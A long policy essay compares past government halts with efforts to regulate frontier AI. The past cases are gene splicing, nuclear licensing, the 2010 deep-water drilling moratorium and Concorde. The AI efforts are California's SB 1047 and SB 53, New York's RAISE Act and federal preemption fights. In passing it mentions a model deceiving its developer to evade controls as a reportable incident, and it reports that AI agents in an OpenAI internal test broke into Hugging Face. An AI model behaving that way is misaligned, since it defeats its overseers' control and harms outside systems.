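Yates and Moss could argue that the rivals were competing for a market with little commercial value, and Concorde's later record largely supported them. That argument is harder to make about frontier AI, which already has many paying customers and willing investors. Legislators who vote to restrain it have to accept a larger commercial loss than those who cancelled the airliner did, and the companies have more to spend on opposing them.

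Yates told the House that the government bought military planes because the country needed them for defense, and that it did not need the airliner for that purpose. Although one of the rivals was the Soviet Union, during the Cold War, the supporters who mentioned its plane feared losing sales and jobs. In terms of the state game, each side put a fairly low weight on its lead. The weight is probably much higher for AI, because the China argument is partly about military power and cyberattacks. The airliner therefore gives little evidence about how Congress would vote on AI while that rivalry continues.

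In one respect, restraint is easier for AI than it was for the airliner. The United States is ahead in AI by a year or two, on Astral Codex Ten's estimate, so it could slow its companies somewhat without immediately falling behind. Legislators stopped the airliner in 1971 even though the country was already behind, with its prototype not due to fly until 1973, and could not expect to catch up later.

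## Halts to gene splicing, nuclear plants and deep-water drilling

Foreign competition mattered little in three other American cases: gene-splicing experiments and nuclear power in the 1970s, and deep-water oil drilling in 2010. If rivalry between states is the main obstacle to restraining companies, these activities should have been easier to control than the supersonic airliner. Governments stopped some of the work quickly, but they also ran into problems unrelated to foreign competition.

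### Gene splicing, 1974–1980

Recombinant DNA research, or gene splicing, joins DNA from different organisms and copies it inside a living cell, often the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In the early 1970s, biologists feared that an altered microbe might escape and make people ill. In 1974 a group headed by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked researchers to hold off on a few types of experiment until they knew more, as Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* recounts. No accident had happened. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, this was the first time scientists in any discipline had voluntarily adopted a moratorium on experiments in a new field.

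In February 1975, more than 140 scientists from the United States and twelve other countries met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that gene-splicing research should continue under strict safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, issued guidelines based on their principles on June 23, 1976. The guidelines matched precautions to risk. The most dangerous permitted experiments needed an isolated laboratory with negative air pressure, and researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside.

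The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that the first version of the rules bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to require the same of researchers they funded. A university laboratory that ignored the rules could lose its grants, but this penalty did not apply to companies that funded their own research.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, went further. The city council held a hearing on the day NIH issued its guidelines, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory. Accounts of what the council did next differ. *A Controversy On Tape* describes a review board of nine citizens and a six-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA experiments, adopted after a second hearing on July 7. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the board had eight members and that the universities agreed, at the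 council's request, to suspend only work at the second-highest containment level. The board questioned experts for months. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and let the research resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

The city's rules bound companies too, which gave Cambridge power over the biotechnology firm Biogen that NIH lacked. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge. The company was then negotiating to build a pilot plant that would grow such bacteria at 100 times the scale the city allowed. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts how Biogen's president sampled water from sewer drains and answered city officials' questions.

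Congress tried to close the gap. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that new legislation was necessary, and the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) heard testimony on three bills. Members of Congress introduced about sixteen over a few years, and many people thought some law was inevitable, but none passed. Hardly anyone disputed the safety standards, which would have been the NIH guidelines, but the bills contained so much administrative detail that there was always something to fight over. Scientists objected, and legislators proposed many amendments. Meanwhile, NIH began relaxing the guidelines as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared, which made a law seem less urgent.

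Many companies followed the guidelines anyway, probably for several reasons. Refusing would have strengthened the case for a federal law and encouraged other cities to copy Cambridge. Compliance also became cheaper as NIH relaxed its rules, and the companies hired from university laboratories, where researchers already worked under the guidelines.

There was some commercial competition even during the moratorium. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, and by 1976 investors were backing Genentech, the first gene-splicing company. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* argues that suspending some experiments made it harder to establish who had invented what. But the companies had no products on sale yet, so a delay did not reduce their sales.

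Advocates of AI regulation draw different lessons from Asilomar. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites it as evidence that scientists may accept research prohibitions when they are unsure they can contain a new threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) stresses that decades of productive research followed under controls, without a documented public health incident. The first lesson seems sound but limited, since the scientists gave up only a few types of experiment for less than a year and helped write the rules for resuming. The safety record behind the second could mean either that the controls prevented accidents or that the experiments were never very dangerous.

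### Nuclear power

In the 1970s a utility needed one federal license to build a commercial reactor and another to operate it, so the government could stop new plants by not issuing licenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did this after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. It issued no new operating licenses for about a year while it revised its safety requirements. Most plants already in operation kept running, but utilities that had finished building new ones had to wait to open them.

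Slower growth in demand for electricity and high interest rates, rather than this pause, ended the growth of American nuclear power. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before the accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand had grown by about 7% a year until the oil shock of 1973 and grew much more slowly afterwards, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned. High interest rates also made plants more expensive to build, because utilities had to pay interest on their loans during construction, before the plants earned any money.

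Regulation was one cause of the rising costs. The NRC changed its requirements while companies were building, which forced them to redo work, and it added more requirements after Three Mile Island. This makes it hard to say how much of a plant's cost was due to safety rules and how much to bad management or expensive credit. But the decline began before the accident and the licensing pause, which probably made recovery less likely.

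California imposed its own halt in 1976, a few days before voters rejected a stricter ballot measure. The state could not certify a new nuclear plant until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste permanently. Another provision required the commission to find that there would be enough interim storage for each plant's spent fuel.

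Utilities sued, arguing that federal law overrode the state's. In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. State Energy Resources Conservation Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but states decide whether they need more power and what it should cost. California argued that without a disposal site, spent fuel could pile up until reactors had to shut down, leaving customers with large and unpredictable bills. The justices accepted this as an economic reason for the law. They would probably have struck down the same moratorium if California had defended it as protection against radiation.

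Tarlock notes in *California Need Not Go Nuclear* that the ruling surprised many observers. He agrees with the result but criticizes the justices for giving little useful guidance on when federal law overrides state law. An abstract titled *Preemption* argues for the ruling on practical grounds, since utilities would have gained the power to decide California's energy policy if federal law had overridden the state's.

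California thus bound its utilities without a federal law and before any major accident. But it may have forbidden plants that nobody would have built, because utilities across the country stopped ordering reactors within two years, even in states with no moratorium. California's utilities also had no reason to fear foreign competitors, since a French utility could not take their customers. Reactor manufacturers did compete abroad, but the utilities could ignore that when deciding what to build in California.

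### Deep-water drilling, 2010

The drilling moratorium is a better test because oil companies wanted to keep working. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP, 52 miles offshore in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act already let the Interior Department suspend offshore operations that threatened serious harm. The main events, most of which the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), a federal appeals court ruling, sets out, were these:

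| 2010 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 28 | Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspends drilling of new deep-water wells for six months |
| June 7 | Hornbeck, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sues; other companies join |
| June 22 | A federal judge in New Orleans blocks the order |
| July 8 | The appeals court refuses to put the judge's ruling on hold |
| July 12 | Salazar replaces the order with a similar one, due to last until November 30 |
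| October 12 | Salazar ends the suspension |

The May order stopped work at 33 wells and barred new drilling permits in water deeper than 500 feet. It allowed production to continue at 591 deep-water wells, according to an industry count in *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies.

Judge Martin Feldman gave his reasons for blocking the order in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010). Federal agencies may not act in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, which means that they must consider the relevant facts and explain how these led to the decision. Feldman thought the government would probably fail this test, for four main reasons:

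- Interior's safety report treated deep water as beginning at 1,000 feet, while the order used 500 feet without explaining why.
- The report analyzed what had happened on one rig and did not show that the 33 others were dangerous. Most of them had passed an inspection since the explosion.
- Salazar seemed not to have considered alternatives, such as suspending each rig until it met the new safety recommendations.
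- The report's summary implied that outside engineers had endorsed the moratorium. Five of the seven engineers whom the National Academy of Engineering had identified said they did not agree with it.

Feldman objected to how Interior had justified this particular pause, but he did not rule that it lacked the power to pause drilling. Hours after the ruling, Salazar announced that he would issue a new order, and he wrote a better justification for it. At a meeting six days later, an Interior official told the industry that a new order was coming, which one executive took as a warning not to spend money on restarting. The ruling therefore had little practical effect, and the appeals court left it in force partly because there was no sign that drilling was about to resume.

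The July order banned drilling by type of equipment instead of by depth, and came with more evidence. The Fifth Circuit later described it as the same "in scope and substance" as the earlier one. Feldman held the government in contempt for working around his ruling and approved about $530,000 in legal fees and costs for the companies. The appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2013 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order.

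Salazar ended the suspension about seven weeks early, as JURIST's *US government lifts deepwater drilling moratorium* (2010) reported. His memorandum, the Interior Department's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, cited new rules on well design and on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. BP had also sealed its well by then, which freed ships and crews to respond to another spill. In this case the government pause did change what companies had to do afterwards. Before drilling again, each company's chief executive had to certify that it complied with the rules, and the company had to show that it could get equipment to contain a blowout. The major oil companies committed $1 billion to develop such equipment.

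In practice, the pause continued after October because the Interior Department was slow to issue permits. Before the spill, it had decided on applications in about two weeks. In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), Judge Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana found that five applications had been waiting between four and about nine months. Interior blamed new rules and a shortage of staff and money. Feldman replied that an agency may refuse a permit but may not leave the application unanswered indefinitely, and gave Interior 30 days to decide on the five.

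The economic damage was smaller than officials had first expected. Interior initially estimated that 23,000 jobs in the region might disappear temporarily. The inter-agency report in September lowered this to between 8,000 and 12,000, mainly because drilling companies had kept most of their crews. It estimated the fall in drilling operators' spending at $1.8 billion over six months. The government had an interest in a low figure because it wrote the report while defending the moratorium, but the report also used employment records that showed no large job losses. Almost all the rigs were still in the Gulf at that point. Ensco later sent one to French Guiana, which shows that companies could move rigs abroad, though not the oil under the Gulf.

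### Conditions that helped

A visible accident made it easier to act. The NRC and Interior stopped work within weeks of a disaster, whereas Congress spent years on gene splicing without passing a law. But the biologists and California both acted before any accident in their field, so an accident is not necessary. An accident may also give regulators a weaker legal case than they expect. Feldman objected that one rig's failure did not prove that the others were dangerous, and an AI company might say the same after a competitor's accident.

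Whether an agency already had the power to stop companies mattered more. The NRC and Interior could act without waiting for Congress. NIH had no such power over companies, and Congress did not grant it even though most people agreed on the safety standards. On this point, AI in the United States looks more like gene splicing in 1977 than oil drilling in 2010. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on shutting down AI systems, points out that a recent executive order on AI risks does not specify who may halt a deployment. The order also declines to authorize mandatory approval before release.

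Regulators also knew whom to stop and where to find them. Interior wrote to the operators of 33 wells, and a nuclear plant is impossible to hide. Frontier AI developers are also easy to identify and find for now, but this could change. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes gathering large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and tracking chip production, so that governments could still restrict training if necessary. It warns that if dangerous models came to run on small clusters, officials would have to monitor those as well. The task would then resemble inspecting every biology laboratory, with far more sites to check than 33 wells.

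NIH could easily enforce its rules because scientists wanted grants and it could withhold them. A similar threat would have less force against privately funded AI developers. A government could still refuse to buy from a developer that ignored its rules, but this would matter mainly to companies that sell a lot to it.

Local politics helped restraint in Cambridge and California and hindered it in Louisiana. Cambridge residents would have lived next to the laboratories, and few of them stood to profit from the research. In the Gulf, about 150,000 jobs were directly related to offshore operations, and Louisiana's governor and senators pressed the administration over the moratorium. This suggests that places with many AI jobs will resist restrictions and places that mostly bear the burdens will welcome them.

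None of these cases involved a government holding back a profitable, growing industry for years. The scientists' moratorium lasted less than a year, the NRC's licensing pause about a year and the drilling suspension less than five months. California's moratorium lasted much longer, but it began when utilities were losing interest in new reactors. The cases are good evidence that a government can impose a short safety pause even if rivalry between states has not eased, but weak evidence about the multi-year limits that some people want for AI.

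### What the history of restraint leaves out

A halt happened in all three cases. Anyone who looks only at such cases will miss the proposals that went nowhere and cannot estimate how often attempts at restraint succeed. The failed bills of 1977 are easy to find because they belong to the famous story of Asilomar, but many other failures are probably forgotten.

However, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that restraint looks rarer than it was because people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones they did not. People may also assume afterwards that a technology a state gave up would never have worked. In an online comment, Maas described a survey of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still needed proper analysis.

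Some of his examples are relevant to the China argument because they involved serious rivals. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Governments also gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that they considered or began. States can evidently show restraint despite rivalry. But these governments were stopping their own military projects, so they did not have to make a private company give up profits.

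The reasons for restraint are often hard to establish. Maas accepts that some governments gave up a technology because they thought it would cost too much or would not work, while others seem to have worried about risk, treaties or public opinion. Some of his non-military examples are disputable. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the limits of early batteries may explain just as much of the decline.

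Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. He thinks countries found it easier to abandon a technology unilaterally when it took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought these conditions were absent or weaker for AI. The point about profitable uses is stronger now that frontier AI has so many paying customers. Barnett and Scher similarly argue that past cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas they expect AI to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before governments would need to stop it.

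## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and the law it passed in 2025

California has twice tried to regulate frontier AI developers, both times when they already had many paying customers and Chinese companies were close behind. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed a less demanding one, SB 53, exactly a year later. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. The rivalry between the United States and China barely changed in that year, so it is unlikely to explain why one bill failed and the other became law.

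### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

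Most of the duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test the model, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. It had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol and publish a version without trade secrets.

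Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. They also included deaths or damage on that scale caused by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The developer would have been barred from releasing the model if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable.

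The bill would not have created a licensing system, because the state would not have approved models in advance. Four professors who supported the bill, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, made that point in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because companies would assess their own risks. But from 2026 it would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and have a senior executive sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

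The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules, seeking damages and a court order to stop the violation. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also face a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers.

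### Amendments and votes

Wiener weakened the bill several times. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists at least six amended versions between May and late August. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* describes the main changes:

- Wiener added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning after Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, and others complained about the burden on small companies.
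- He gave up a planned new agency for large AI models and moved its work to an existing one.
- He removed the threat of perjury charges against developers who certified a model as reasonably safe and turned out to be wrong.
- He limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

The last three changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) said the new version was halfway between the original bill and the one it had asked for. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that the audits could drift away from the main safety questions.

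The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom did not mention China or foreign competition in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence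 about how AI capabilities were developing.

In the veto message, Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom's objection to size thresholds probably did not decide the veto, because the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He may have minded a badly drawn threshold less when the duties attached to it were lighter. He also worried that the bill could curtail innovation, and pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

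### What the letters gave as reasons

The most common objection was that Washington should regulate frontier AI. OpenAI (2024) made this the main argument of its letter to Wiener, writing that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with weapons risks. The letter mentioned China once, where OpenAI wrote that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". OpenAI used this point to argue for federal rules over state rules, not against regulation itself. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

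Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, came closest to the plain China argument. It warned Wiener that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, so this was the worst time to impose new burdens. It also feared that developers would leave for other states and countries, including China. But most of its letter was about startups. The firm argued that the $100 million threshold would soon catch many of them, but its evidence was weak, because it cited how much startups had raised, not what they had spent on training a single model. Newsom complained that the same threshold would miss dangerous small models.

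Two Silicon Valley Democrats in the US House, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the science of testing AI was too undeveloped to support such a restrictive law (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They expected the bill to discourage developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, and so to strengthen the largest companies. Near the end of the letter, they added that America's lead over China was "by no means guaranteed" and that lawmakers should take care not to damage innovation.

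They had also joined six other California Democrats in asking Newsom for a veto. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes the eight calling it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users do with their products.

Business groups made similar arguments. ThePrint reported that Meta told Wiener the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of opponents objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), warned of harm to innovation, California's economy and national security. After the veto, the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have put California's position as a global innovation hub at risk.

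The professors did not believe that companies would leave. They wrote that the bill applied to every developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, and that it would be "absurd" to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over basic safety tests. They also argued in the bill's favor that it was less restrictive than the rules in Europe and China. Anthropic did not mention China. It thought the federal government might in theory be the best regulator, but expected Congress to act too late.

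| Document | Position | China or foreign competition | Other main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom | Against | Not mentioned | Size thresholds, lack of evidence, innovation |
| OpenAI | Against | Once, as a reason for federal rules | Federal primacy, talent leaving California |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Prominent | Thresholds, liability, open models, jobs |
| Lofgren and Eshoo | Against | Once, near the end | Lack of evidence, open models, federal primacy |
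| Anthropic | Cautiously for | Not mentioned | Honest safety plans, liability as an incentive, a slow Congress |
| Bengio and colleagues | For | Only to call China's rules stricter | Severity of the risks, weakness of voluntary promises |

Three of the four opponents in the table mentioned China, but only Andreessen Horowitz gave it much weight. The governor, whose veto stopped the bill, did not mention it.

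This tally is small and leaves out Meta and the trade groups. It also covers only the reasons people gave in writing, which may not be their real ones. A company may prefer to talk about China rather than its own costs, and a governor may worry about China without mentioning it in a veto message. People who want to protect "innovation" may be thinking partly of foreign rivals. Still, opponents could have raised most of these objections even if China had no AI industry. They would still have wanted federal rules and feared for open models, and California would still have worried about losing companies to Texas.

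### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a group of experts on frontier AI policy. Its report emphasized transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, includes the text of the law as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, law |
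|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | All developers of covered models | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | In place before training, then published | Published |
| Unreasonably risky models | Release forbidden | No ban |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
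| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Damages for harm | Attorney general could seek them | No new liability |
| Whistle-blower protection | All employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators had in them. Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading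 statements about any of this.

The company decides what to put in its framework, but the attorney general can sue if the company does not follow it, which turns a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. However, the company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer under pressure from a faster rival could therefore legally lower its own standard, though doing so would bring some bad publicity.

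SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft or escape of a model if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, theft or loss of control generally counts only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic level. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls also counts, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and only if it materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The state may therefore never learn of many near misses that would warn it of worse accidents.

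A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to all of the law's duties. That is almost certainly less than a developer gains by going fast, unless the attorney general can count many violations at once. The law also does little to stop companies from hiding their newest AI models, the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical model. Developers need not publish anything about a particular AI model until they release it, and rivals do not see the confidential summaries.

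### Why the second bill succeeded

The two bills had about equal support in the legislature. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 8 on SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and 30 to 9 on SB 1047. But SB 53's content was different, which gave the companies less reason to oppose it and Newsom fewer reasons to veto it.

The largest developers were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. The legislature found in the law itself that major developers published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported consistently. In 2024 Anthropic named itself, Google and OpenAI as companies with safety plans of this kind. A developer can also meet the duty to report on a new model with the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a release. For these companies, the law's main effect is that they can no longer stop publishing or mislead people about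 what they do. It also helps them by making less careful competitors do some of the same work.

SB 53 also addressed specific objections to SB 1047. It exempts startups with little revenue from most of its duties. It dropped the shutdown rule and the liability, so developers of open models had less to fear. OpenAI wanted federal rules, and SB 53 partly grants this, since the state may let developers report incidents under a federal standard that is at least as strict. Lofgren and Eshoo had opposed SB 1047 but praised its whistle-blower protection, public reporting, and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers. SB 53 kept all three. *California’s SB 53*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, concludes that the narrower bill satisfied "some but not all critics".

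Federal policy had also changed. In his veto message, Newsom had pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body preparing guidance on national security risks. A January 2025 executive order then targeted Biden-era safety measures. When Newsom signed SB 53, he stressed that there was no comprehensive federal framework, so the federal change may have made a state law look more necessary. Because the bill, the expert report and federal policy all changed in the same year, nobody can say exactly how much each one mattered.

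The signing of SB 53 refutes the claim that rivalry prevents any binding rule. It does not refute Amodei's milder claim that rivalry limits how strict a rule can be, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information. The veto is more informative about the milder claim, since the vetoed bill was strict enough to burden developers and Newsom gave domestic reasons for rejecting it. But a governor is not responsible for military competition with China, and a president deciding on a similar bill would probably give that competition more weight.

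### The law in force, and other states

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and it is still hard to tell whether companies have changed their conduct. Anyone can read the published frameworks and the reports on new models, but the incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. State officials will start publishing anonymized summaries of the incidents and of whistle-blower reports in 2027. Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, and that office has no auditor's report to help it determine whether a company has broken its own framework.

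New York's legislature began with a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it sent to Governor Kathy Hochul in 2025. That version, like SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave companies 72 hours to report incidents. Like California's governor, Hochul accepted only a weaker version, signing it that December after negotiating amendments that lowered the fines and moved it closer to California's law. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have to register from November 2026.

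California abandoned the annual audits it had planned for 2026, but the idea has returned in Illinois, where SB 315 provides for them from 2028. California legislators also introduced two bills on outside checks in 2025. SB 813 proposed private organizations that would certify the safety of AI developers' models, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state.

Federal law could preempt all these laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove the duties California imposes without replacing them.

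## Why Congress has passed no law on frontier AI

By early December 2026, Congress had not regulated frontier developers or overridden the state laws that do. Republican leaders and the White House have tried since 2025 to stop states from writing AI rules. Most supporters of safety rules refuse to give up state laws unless a strong federal law replaces them. This dispute over preemption has shaped the main federal bills on frontier AI.

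### The campaign against state laws

In mid-2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a tax and spending bill. They were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, but under the Byrd rule senators can strike anything from such a bill that has little to do with the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of receiving broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Some senators who voted to remove it may have supported it earlier, because senators often join the winning side once the result is clear. But the moratorium offered no federal rule in exchange, and almost no senator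 was willing to vote for it on those terms.

President Trump continued the campaign with Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. It opens with a version of the China argument, that the United States is racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and must free its companies from cumbersome regulation. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the same broadband program. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

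The White House also pressed state legislatures directly. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that in June Fiefia unseated a state senator in the Republican primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

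On March 20 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its framework asked legislators to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). None of these goals would require a frontier developer to test a model for catastrophic risks. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can override laws like Colorado's AI Act. By then Colorado had replaced the act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Such pressure can evidently weaken state laws, but only Congress can clearly override them.

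### From one draft to three bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a House bill that preempted state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her. On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act. It combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could cover all three state laws on frontier developers.

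Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A total of 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban. They expected technology companies to use the ban in court to strike down state measures.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into eleven bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is "Federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence". The bill would still have barred states from adding their own requirements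 for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53, which has no audit requirement.

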